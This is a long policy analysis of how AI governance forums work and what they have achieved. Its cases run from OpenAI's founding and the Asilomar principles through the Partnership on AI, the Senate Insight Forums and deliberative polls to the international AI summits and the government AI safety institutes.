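| 14 August | DeepMind's board meets at SpaceX |
| October | Altman and Musk discuss a $100 million funding commitment |
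| 22 November | Musk wants to announce $1 billion and offers to cover any shortfall |
| 11 December | OpenAI launches |

Musk therefore can't have got the idea of a competing laboratory from the board meeting. He had agreed to Altman's plan about seven weeks before he hosted the meeting, which was supposed to oversee DeepMind. Neither account places Altman at the meeting, and he had wanted a rival to Google since at least May.

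This conclusion depends on the date of the board meeting, and the accounts conflict. Isaacson describes the meeting before Musk's conversation with President Obama in May 2015, an order that would also put it before Altman's first email. If that order is right, disappointment with the board might have made Musk more receptive to Altman's proposal. But the August date is more credible. Isaacson gives no date for the meeting, whereas Metz and colleagues give an exact one and had three sources who knew about the gathering. Isaacson also places the quarrel with Page in 2013, two years earlier than they do.

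The meeting could still have made OpenAI larger or brought its launch forward. In June, Altman asked Musk to help govern the laboratory and perhaps visit once a month. By November, Musk was willing to spend less time on SpaceX and Tesla, and wrote that he must "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement". A disappointing meeting with Google's leaders could plausibly explain why his commitment grew over those five months, but so could the quarrel with Page, the dinner with Altman, or the enthusiasm of the researchers who were joining. The compilation has no emails between 24 June and 20 November, when the two men would have been most likely to discuss the board. The October exchange that The Verge describes is about money and governance.

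The meeting may have influenced one part of that exchange. Altman proposed that OpenAI have its own safety board, with himself and Musk as the first members, to act as a "second key" before the release of anything dangerous. Musk had just seen a board with little apparent power and may have wanted one that could block a release. But the June plan had already given a small group the final say over how to use the technology.

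The meeting more plausibly influenced Hoffman. Altman's June list of possible governors included Bill Gates and two other wealthy technologists, but not Hoffman. He attended the meeting in August and was funding OpenAI by December. But he had known Musk since they worked at PayPal, so he could easily have heard about the project some other way.

Musk described his motives in court in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he traced OpenAI's origins to an exchange in which Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours his own species. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* reports that he also testified to paying closer attention to AI after meetings with Obama and Google failed to address its risks. The meetings with Google may have included the one at SpaceX. ABC News quotes Musk giving a more strategic reason, that he wanted a "counterpoint"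 to a company that had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent".

Musk gave all of this testimony more than a decade after the events, while suing to show that OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the verdict does not settle which of his reasons mattered most in 2015. The emails are better evidence because Musk and Altman wrote them when neither was trying to win a lawsuit.

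Mallaby leans towards thinking a race between AI companies was inevitable, but the reviewer disagrees and blames Altman and Musk for much of it. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single team that could develop the technology carefully. But companies were already competing for researchers in 2012, when Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu bid against one another for Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. Google won at $44 million. OpenAI certainly made the contest for researchers fiercer. On the day it launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers for the whole team, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000.

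In stag hunt terms, contact seems to have lowered, or at least not raised, Musk's confidence in his rival's restraint. Two months after the launch, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The board had let people outside Google see DeepMind's plans but had given them no evident power over those plans. A member who distrusted what he saw could do little except leave or, if he was rich, start a competitor.

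### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute held its next large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. The 2015 grant recipients first spent two days presenting their work. AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers then met for a conference of two and a half days (Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*). Musk and Hassabis came, as did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

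This time the organisers wanted a text that most of the field could accept. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they collected opinions from existing reports on AI, merged overlapping ones into a list of principles, and asked participants for changes before the conference. At Asilomar, small groups criticised the revised list, added principles and wrote competing versions of others. The organisers then surveyed everyone on each version and kept only those with at least 90% support.

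Twenty-three principles passed. The first sets the goal of research as "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence", as reproduced in Principus' *Asilomar Principles* (2019). Others cover funding for safety research, privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The threshold prevented a bare majority from imposing its view, but it also favoured wording that opponents could interpret in their own way.

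One example is the principle that, without a consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's abilities. The computer scientist Dan Weld agreed with it as a scientist but disliked its hint that superhuman AI might come soon, which he saw as a distraction from unemployment and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible. Both men signed, even though they disagreed about the danger it referred to.

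According to Wikipedia's *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed the Asilomar principles. They included Musk, Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director. California's legislature endorsed the principles within two years, in 2018, which is quick for an unofficial text. But the resolution was not binding, so California did not have to do anything differently.

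The fifth principle, that teams developing AI should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, matters most for rivals. It does not forbid them to compete, and it leaves open what counts as cutting corners, how teams should cooperate, and who would notice if they didn't.

OpenAI seemed to take the idea seriously at first. In its April 2018 charter, it worried that a race in the late stages of developing general AI would leave too little time for safety. It promised that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This went further than the Asilomar text. But OpenAI's founders had worried about such a race before the conference, and the charter let OpenAI decide when another project had met those conditions.

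Musk's private messages were less cooperative. A month before Asilomar, he worried that OpenAI was not on course to catch up with DeepMind and that making it a non-profit had reduced the sense of urgency. A year after the conference, he told its leaders that they faced "certain failure relative to Google" without "immediate and dramatic action". He soon left OpenAI's board. In March 2023 he signed another letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. That same month he told Isaacson that he was starting an AI company to make AI safe. He announced the company, xAI, in July, as Pastis (2023) reported. At the 2026 trial, the judge pointed out that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

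None of this strictly broke the fifth principle, because a person can start a competitor without cutting corners on safety. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 came closer to breaking it. Until then, companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. According to Mallaby, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product, which it had built but was holding back. About five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Hurrying a release does not prove that OpenAI skipped a safety test. But the two companies evidently had no way to check a rumour, which an agreement to cooperate should at least have given them.

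The signatories agreed in 2017, when no company was selling a general-purpose chatbot and promising restraint was easy. The promise became harder to keep once customers appeared. The later behaviour of Musk and OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that anyone signed in bad faith, but good evidence that a principle without a test or a penalty won't restrain companies that expect their rivals to race.

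### The Partnership on AI

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI, a standing organisation to study the effects of AI and recommend good practice. Apple soon joined its board. The Partnership also invited civil society, and by 2020 more than half of its 100-plus members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*.

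The Partnership struggled to keep its varied membership together. In 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese company to join, but it later left, citing the high fees and its own financial troubles. This left the Partnership with no Chinese member, according to *Baidu leaves Partnership on AI*.

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI (PAI) about a year before resigning in October 2020. It had hoped that the Partnership would help set standards and enforce accountability, but warned when it joined that ethical principles would not be enough without binding safeguards. In its resignation letter, Access Now said that civil society had an increasingly small role, and that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or led them to consult civil society systematically.

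Access Now's second reason was that it wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, were well-known sellers of the technology, while other members, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International, supported bans. Because the Partnership sought consensus among its members, it was unlikely to endorse a ban.

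The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that its programmes were only two years old. She said membership had already led companies to make some small changes, citing, among other examples, Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect faked videos, which the Partnership oversaw. She also believed its work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but she declined to name the companies. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could be most useful.

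Lyons had a fair point about time, since two years is short for changing large companies. But her named example shows companies joining a research project, which is a smaller step than changing a product or giving up a sale. Outsiders can't check her unnamed examples. They couldn't trace influence through the Partnership's policy papers either, because it rarely revealed which members had contributed to them.

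In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to police. Under public pressure, they changed their conduct within weeks on an issue that the Partnership had left open. Years of discussion with human rights groups may have prepared some employees to argue for the decision, but the timing suggests that the protests prompted it.

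The Partnership did take positions on other subjects. It opposed using algorithms to decide which defendants to hold before trial, a position from which its largest corporate members had little to lose. It also asked governments to create special visas for AI researchers, which would have helped those members recruit.

Access Now's letter gives one dissatisfied member's judgement, and groups that stayed may have seen benefits that Access Now did not. No independent assessor evaluated the companies both before and after they joined. Unlike the Global Network Initiative, the Partnership did not require regular reviews of its members' conduct, so neither Access Now nor Lyons had the evidence to settle the argument.

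After the dispute, the Partnership on AI (2021) described its job as connecting the people who build AI with those who study it or feel its effects. According to *Partnership on AI*, it announced a public database of harmful AI incidents in November 2020 and made Rebecca Finlay its chief executive the following year. It now mainly brings members together to write voluntary guidance. In 2023 it published guidance on releasing large AI models safely and a framework for labelling and handling AI-generated media, which OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC supported. Supporters of the framework publish case studies of how they apply it, so outsiders can see some of what named companies do, although the companies write the accounts themselves. Also in 2023, leading developers founded a separate body, the Frontier Model Forum, which admits only companies, to work on the dangers of their most advanced models.

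## How are such forums designed, and what does each choice cost?

The Partnership on AI seated companies that sold facial recognition beside groups that wanted to ban it, so it never took a side. The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies, which makes agreement easier but leaves nobody to speak for the people its members' products might harm. Most of an organiser's choices involve a similar trade-off. Mediators in wars have studied these trade-offs for longer than anyone in AI, and one of their main worries is that people change their minds at a meeting and then go home to colleagues who haven't.

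### Kelman's workshops

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, began running workshops for Israelis and Palestinians in the early 1970s. Usually three to six people from each side met for two and a half days, with a few academics as facilitators. The facilitators spent several hours with each side alone beforehand. Once the two sides were together, the facilitators first asked them to explain their needs and fears. The group then discussed, without having to reach an agreement, what solution might meet both sets of needs, what obstacles would stop politicians from adopting it, and how the two sides could help each other overcome them.

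Kelman mostly invited people with influence but no government post, such as journalists, retired officers and academics who advised leaders. They could explore ideas more freely than officials, but then had to persuade people at home. Kelman saw that the conditions that help participants change their minds can also make it harder for them to persuade others. In *Coalitions Across Conflict Lines* (1993), he argued that the bond between participants should stay uneasy, because people who grow too close to the other side lose credibility with their own.

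From 1990 to 1993, Kelman and Nadim Rouhana repeatedly convened the same group. Several Palestinian members joined their side's official negotiating team, and several Israeli members took posts in the government elected in 1992. Kelman later credited the workshops with preparing negotiators, spreading ideas and improving the political mood, though he did not claim they produced the Oslo accord of 1993. This is an organiser's account of his own work, and people willing to spend years talking to the other side were likely candidates for a peace delegation anyway.

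The dialogue in Tajikistan that grew out of the Dartmouth Conferences followed a similar course. Its members met six times in about a year before official peace talks opened in April 1994, and some of them became delegates to those talks.

In both cases, ideas reached governments partly because participants later took official jobs. The same could happen in AI, where people often move between companies, campaign groups and government. *AI Triad* notes that two of the three speakers at Harvard's November 2025 debate had recently been advisers in the US government.

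### Who convenes and who pays

A powerful host can get almost anyone to come. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, hosted nine AI Insight Forums with one other Democrat and two Republicans. They thought committee hearings were not enough, partly because AI falls under so many committees. Between September and December they heard 165 guests, according to Fortune (2023). Few chief executives would refuse a Senate leader who can bring a bill to a vote. But committees still had to write the bills, and the four hosts could only encourage them to do so.

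A charity has less influence, but it can choose its funders. Fathom, an American non-profit, relies on philanthropy and refuses donations from companies, including AI developers. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes its three-day meeting of policymakers, technologists, labour advocates, religious leaders and national security experts. Refusing company money protects Fathom from the suspicion that a developer bought the agenda, but Fathom has its own aims. It promotes independent verification organisations, which would check AI systems, and its report on the workshops recommends them.

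### Guests, rank and numbers

Inviting famous guests can attract more decision-makers. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman were among the 22 guests at the first Insight Forum, and more than 65 senators came, according to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023). The guests at the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, knew that subject far better and included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but only two senators besides the hosts attended any of it. The first forum's novelty explains part of the difference, though an organiser who wants decision-makers to listen may need to invite some celebrities.

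The choice of guests can tilt a forum towards industry. About 60% of the guests at the first forum were prominent people from technology companies, and the chief executives gave prepared remarks. The balance improved at some later sessions, but the ninth, on national security, had only two civil liberties groups and one union among its 21 guests. Most of the others came from technology, defence and related policy groups. The technology companies asked for more government spending on military AI, and the group spent little time on its dangers. Matthew Biggs, the union president, had to make the case for strict oversight of the money.

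Rank also affects what guests can say. At the Ashby Workshops, national security specialists represented Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on one panel. They admitted that even the people building these systems struggle to explain to policymakers how fast the field is moving. A specialist usually knows more than a chief executive about how a test works but can't promise that the company will run it, so an organiser who wants both detail and commitment needs two people from each company.

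The more people a forum includes, the less time each has to speak. The fourth Insight Forum gave 16 guests two hours, or seven and a half minutes each if the senators didn't speak. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about bias in banking but had no time to speak again. A Kelman workshop with a dozen participants and 15 hours of discussion gives each 75 minutes. But a small group leaves people out, and they may have the power to block whatever it agrees.

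### Open or closed doors

People speak more frankly in private and can change their position without looking weak. A developer's head of safety can admit that a test failed, and a senator can ask a basic question. The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, wanted an "unvarnished discussion" between people who seldom meet. They got some of that at the fourth forum, where Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, described how its software had helped catch child predators, and a labour leader replied that employers had used such tools to watch workers. Several people in the room told Miller that Ton-That got a lot of time to speak, partly because the format was looser than a hearing.

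Secrecy also lets powerful guests lobby without an audience. Fortune (2023) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that big technology companies were getting "special treatment", and that Senator Josh Hawley objected that monopolists were helping to shape their own regulation. Schumer answered that senators needed to hear from experts on a highly technical subject, which is a good reason to invite experts but doesn't explain why the press was excluded.

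The first forum had the drawbacks of secrecy and little of the benefit. Senators could submit written questions but could not question the guests directly, according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* pointed out that prepared speeches do little to help lawmakers ask questions without fear of looking uninformed. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* reported that experts were answering questions by the third and fourth forums.

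Guests also described the closed sessions to reporters, so the public heard about them from whoever chose to talk. The hosts later published the guest lists and many of the guests' written statements, so anyone could compare a company's requests with the senators' recommendations. Publishing the statements does little to reduce candour, because they give guests' opening positions and any later concessions stay private. Fathom used the Chatham House Rule and published only quotations that the speakers had approved. Readers learn that somebody thought "worker anxiety is through the roof", but not who it was or whether that person is an employer.

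Speaking openly at a forum can expose participants to public criticism. The Curve, a conference in Berkeley that first met in November 2024, gathers a few hundred people from AI companies, policy groups and rival schools of thought about AI risk. At its second meeting, in October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark spoke about his fear of the systems that companies like his were building, and he later published the remarks. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded by accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would suit it. Another executive with the same fears might prefer to discuss them only at a closed meeting.

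A reasonable compromise is to keep the discussion private but publish the guest list, the funders and any conclusions. Kelman had stronger reasons for secrecy, because Israeli law banned contact with officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization from 1986 to 1993. Companies that want to influence a law face no comparable danger, and the public has more right to know they attended.

### Speeches, arguments and exercises

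Schumer opened the eighth forum by giving each of the 17 guests up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", slang for the chances that AI ends in catastrophe or goes well. Russell noticed that the guests who put the chance of doom at zero were almost exactly those with money at stake. He also disliked the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. The forecasting studies suggest that people who know the subject seldom change such numbers, and stating one in front of senators gives them a position to defend. The forum moved on to solutions in its second hour, but some guests wanted more time for them.

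At Harvard, the moderator, Jonathan Zittrain, put one speaker's argument to another. After discussing with Amba Kak whether spreading AI more widely would weaken the big companies, he asked Brian McGrail whether it would also make AI safer. McGrail, who had come to speak about catastrophe, agreed with Kak that concentrated power was a major threat and suggested using antitrust law against it. Two speeches in a row might not have revealed this agreement. Zittrain also asked the audience to hum for the camp they favoured and heard some uncertainty and overlap. A second hum at the end is an easy way to find out whether a debate has changed anyone's mind.

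In exercises, people work together on a task instead of defending a view. At the Ashby Workshops, one group played out negotiations between the United States and China over AI. They concluded that the best time for diplomacy might be when America had a technological advantage, because China would then have most to gain from a deal. They also found that they had to agree on what America wanted before they could negotiate abroad. Another group responded to a scenario in which AI could replace every job by 2030. According to Fathom, they arrived with ideas about retraining and unemployment insurance and left asking what human participation in the economy is for.

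This is an organiser's impression and doesn't show whether the participants acted differently afterwards. Participants can also draw false lessons from an exercise, since those playing a foreign government can only guess what it would accept. Exercises are more reliable for finding problems on one's own side, such as the lack of an agreed American position. AI companies could use a rehearsal to find out who would have the authority to delay a release if a test went wrong just before launch.

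### A signed text or none

Organisers who want a text have to decide how much agreement to give up for precision. When Schumer asked the guests at the first Insight Forum whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, they all raised their hands. The question was broad enough for Musk, Zuckerberg and the head of the main union federation to agree. The guests disagreed about how the government should regulate AI, for example on whether Congress should create a new agency.

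The hosts never asked their guests to sign anything, which kept the meetings from turning into bargaining over wording. In May 2024 they published their own 31-page roadmap, which left some of the disputes to committees. At the seventh forum, the actors' union wanted a federal right over a person's voice and likeness, and endorsed a draft bill. The film studios wanted stronger protection for free speech before they would support it. In the roadmap, the hosts asked committees to "consider whether there is a need for legislation". They also asked committees for a framework to decide when developers should have to let others test a model before release.

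The roadmap was much more definite about money. The senators wanted federal spending on non-military AI to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. They took this figure from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired that commission. He was also a guest at the first and last Insight Forums, and Schumer put some of the first questions to him at the last one. Many universities and companies wanted the same money, so this doesn't prove that Schmidt captured the process. But the most precise number in the roadmap came from a report that was two years old when the forums began, so little of the credit for it belongs to them.

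Signed statements can put more pressure on their signatories, which is one reason the International Dialogues on AI Safety issue them. But any participant can weaken the wording by threatening not to sign. A meeting that ends without a statement avoids that problem, though outsiders then have a harder time telling whether it achieved anything.

### One meeting or several, and who follows up

Only a handful of guests came to more than one of the nine Insight Forums, so few could return with a colleague's objection or a better proposal, as Kelman's participants did. But changing the guests let the senators hear about copyright, elections and weapons from people who knew each field. A continuing group costs more, and its senior members may start sending deputies. It is still a better choice when the aim is to change a few people's minds, as the Soviet physicists' slow conversion on missile defence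 suggests.

The hosts left the follow-up to the Senate's committees, and little came of it. The clearest success is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The roadmap had encouraged committees to consider legislation on this. But Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, took up the issue after a classmate circulated fake nude pictures of a teenage girl in Texas. Klobuchar had attended some of the forums, which may have helped a little, but the girl's story and the lack of any powerful opponent explain the law better.

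Congress has done less about the most advanced models. In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before November's elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Just over three years after Schumer's guests all raised their hands, binding safeguards for these models were still stalled. The forums may have made senators better informed, but they did not set deadlines for committees.

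### When the public deliberates and companies listen

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, uses a very different design. For its Industry-Wide Forum in November 2025, the lab asked 503 members of the public in the United States and India how AI agents should behave. Agents are AI systems that act for a user, for example by making purchases. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part.

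The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the method as deliberative polling, which Fishkin also used with American voters in 2019. This time the participants, chosen to be representative of each country, met online in small AI-moderated groups. They answered the same kind of survey before and after the discussions, so the lab could measure how their opinions changed.

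Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* found that participants supported agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more willing to accept these uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before the final step. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents that asked about their cultural norms to ones that guessed from location or language.

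A representative sample of the public keeps the largest organizations from dominating the discussion, and its members have no public record to defend or product to sell. But the companies are not obliged to follow their advice, and the questions are narrow. Participants discussed how people should use agents and where agents would be most valuable, which is useful to a company that has already decided to build them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* said the forum would help companies learn what users want. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the strongest American models, were not among the six companies.

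There is little evidence that these forums changed what any company did. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part in Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual worlds. Meta says the forum contributed directly to its decision to offer "mute assist", which automatically detects speech in public spaces. This is the best example of a forum leading to a product change, though it relies on Meta's own account. BIT, a consultancy that helped with Meta's earlier forum on climate misinformation, lists several steps Meta took on climate content but does not show that the forum caused them.

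Meta's summary of the AI agents forum, updated four months after the event, mentions no change to any product or policy. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests they confirmed what the company was already doing. Four months is a short time in which to change a product, and Stanford planned an invitation-only symposium for July 2026 that would contribute to guidelines on building agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta had promised to publish more about how it uses results, and the lab had promised to hold calls with past participants. A sympathetic adviser who had seen Meta's process from the inside, quoted by The Living Library, still thought it needed to be more open and give participants more power.

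### A worked design

Suppose a charity wants three fictional developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, to give outside testers thirty days with every new model. The table compares a forum designed for that purpose with one designed to teach newly elected legislators about AI.

| Choice | Agree on thirty days of testing | Teach new legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Charity with no developer funding | The legislature |
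| Guests | Two from each developer, two testers, one official | Thirty legislators and six experts who disagree |
| Doors | Closed, with guests and funders named | Open, plus a private hour for basic questions |
| Method | Rehearsal of a release, then drafting | Short talks and long questioning |
| Text | Signed, with a number in it | None |
| Meetings | Three over four months | One day, and a refresher six months later |
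| Follow-up | Assessor checks the next two releases | Survey before, after and at six months |

Before the opening meeting in the first design, an assessor records how long each company gave testers for its last three models. A facilitator then visits each company to ask what it would lose by giving testers thirty days and what it expects its rivals to do. If Cedar refuses to come, the others can still draft a promise that takes effect when Cedar joins.

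Each developer sends its head of safety and the executive who sets release dates. At the first meeting, they rehearse a month in which a rival launches early, to find out what reasons they would give for cutting the tests short. A lawyer is present to keep the talks within antitrust law. At the second meeting, they write a draft that contains the number thirty, which they take back to their companies. Birch's lawyers may still cross the number out, but this time the group has another meeting to argue about it. Critics outside the industry also see the draft before the chief executives sign the final version.

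This design covers only one safety practice, and a company could release a model during the four months of talks. People who think the three companies should not be building such models at all can comment on the draft but have no seat in the talks.

Teaching legislators requires almost the opposite choices. Rival experts are essential because newcomers are easily swayed by the first speaker they hear. For the same reason, the organiser might draw the speaking order by lot. A joint text would only push the experts towards vague wording. If the charity wanted to learn what the public would accept, it would need a representative sample like Stanford's. It should also get the companies to promise in advance to answer every recommendation publicly by a fixed date, including the ones they reject.

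## Have summits and UN meetings changed what governments do about AI?

Britain hosted ministers, company leaders and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 for the first of four large intergovernmental summits on AI. The series has no permanent secretariat to hold governments to what they agreed at the previous summit. Each host chooses its own guests, subject and closing text, and the subject has moved far from the dangers Britain wanted to discuss.

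### From safety to investment and access

Britain limited the Bletchley agenda to the risks of the most capable models. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Getting the United States and China to sign the same text was a diplomatic success, but the declaration committed neither to anything an outsider could check.

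Two other results were more practical. The governments commissioned a scientific report on the risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading developers that states should help test new models before release.

The report is the easiest result to credit to the summit, because no other group of governments was planning one. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, which appeared in January 2025. It gave officials a common account of the evidence, but showing that any of them acted on it is much harder.

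South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. They planned to bring proposals to the next summit, in France. China took part in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement.

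The Paris summit of February 2025 set no thresholds. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, says the organisers left the companies' Seoul promises off the programme and gave little attention to Bengio's report. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Campos runs a group that campaigns for stricter risk management, so he was likely to be disappointed, but the lack of follow-up is documented.

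President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce $112 billion for AI, most of it from private and foreign sources. The summit probably did not produce much of that money. The United Arab Emirates, the largest single source, had signed its agreement with France four days before the summit opened.

About 60 countries signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice President J.D. Vance warned in Paris against heavy regulation. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, later said Vance's purpose was to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Britain said the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

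The summits began to shift away from safety in 2024, before Donald Trump and Vance were elected, when France named its meeting the AI Action Summit and chose broad themes, including jobs and culture. Macron wanted to show that Europe could compete with America and China. The new American government then made it much harder to return the summits' focus to safety.

India, the host in February 2026, had another reason to broaden the agenda. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate and worry more about being left without the technology, so a summit on access gave most of those attending what they wanted. The UN collected over 1,500 written submissions on AI governance in the first half of 2026. Governments were the only group to put help with building skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A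 summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The New Delhi declaration has seven "chakras", or pillars, and the motto "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that 89 countries and the EU endorsed it. MeriTalk reported that the United States signed alongside China, Russia and Iran. Fortune (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

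The American signature was only a limited reversal. On 20 February, the day before the declaration came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the US delegation, said in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The declaration is voluntary and has no enforcement, so the US could sign it without changing that policy.

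### Did Bletchley lead to the AI safety institutes?

The strongest argument that the summits changed what governments do is that Bletchley led to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two within a week of each other, around the time of the summit, but both governments had started the work months earlier.

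| Date in 2023 | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | Government announces a £100 million taskforce on general-purpose models; Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | White House meets the heads of leading developers |
| June | Sunak announces the summit; days later he says the three companies will give Britain early access to models | |
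| July | | Seven companies promise the White House that outsiders will test their models before release |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute | |
| 30 October | | President Joe Biden orders developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and officials to write testing guidelines |
| 1 November | Summit opens | Vice President Kamala Harris, in London for the summit, announces a US institute |
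| 2 November | Government launches the institute; states and companies agree on testing | |

The discussions at Bletchley therefore can't have persuaded either government to set up an institute. Britain's institute was its existing taskforce, made permanent and renamed. The promise of early access also came before the summit, only days after Sunak said he would hold one.

The summit could still have mattered as a deadline. Sunak needed something to show his guests, and the Americans had good reason not to arrive with less than their hosts. Without the summit, Britain would probably have kept its taskforce, and Biden's order would probably have given the testing work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency which later housed the US institute. It is much less certain that either government would have created a separate institute that year.

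The case for an effect is better in other countries. Japan opened an institute in February 2024, and South Korea, Canada and Singapore had theirs by the end of that year. Governments agreed in Seoul to form an international network, and the American government hosted the first meeting of its ten members in San Francisco in November 2024. These countries are unlikely to have chosen the same kind of body, under nearly the same name, without the British and American example and a series of meetings where they could compare approaches, though some might have copied the example without the meetings.

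### What the institutes can do

An institute's staff test, for example, whether a model can break into a computer network, work for long periods without supervision or help an amateur make a pathogen. They also try to get round the developer's safeguards. They then report their findings to the developer and to government security officials. Neither the British nor the American institute can demand access to a model or block its release.

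Access therefore depends on the companies' goodwill, and it came slowly. In April 2024, ten months after the promise to Sunak, Politico reported that most of the companies had not let the British institute test their models before release. The US institute signed formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested new models from both companies before release.

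The agreement on testing at Bletchley probably didn't lead to these tests. The companies had promised access before the summit, failed at first to provide it, and then gave it under contracts that officials negotiated one by one. But the summit made other governments and the press more aware of the promise, which made the delay in 2024 more embarrassing.

The institutes also survived a change in political priorities. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not to work on bias or free speech. Trump had cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day in office, and in June 2025 his government renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also gave the centre more work on the security risks of foreign models and made it the industry's main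 contact for voluntary testing. The international network dropped "safety" from its name that December.

But the testing continued. Tanner and colleagues record that in May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements for tests before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This raised the number of companies with such agreements from two to five, under an administration that wanted to stop talking about AI safety. Officials probably kept testing because they found it useful for national security, which they could see without attending a summit.

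CAISI's position is less secure than that suggests. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only an advisory role. Tanner and colleagues find no stated purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether the order covers a model, and they could not tell whether the scheme would include CAISI's tests.

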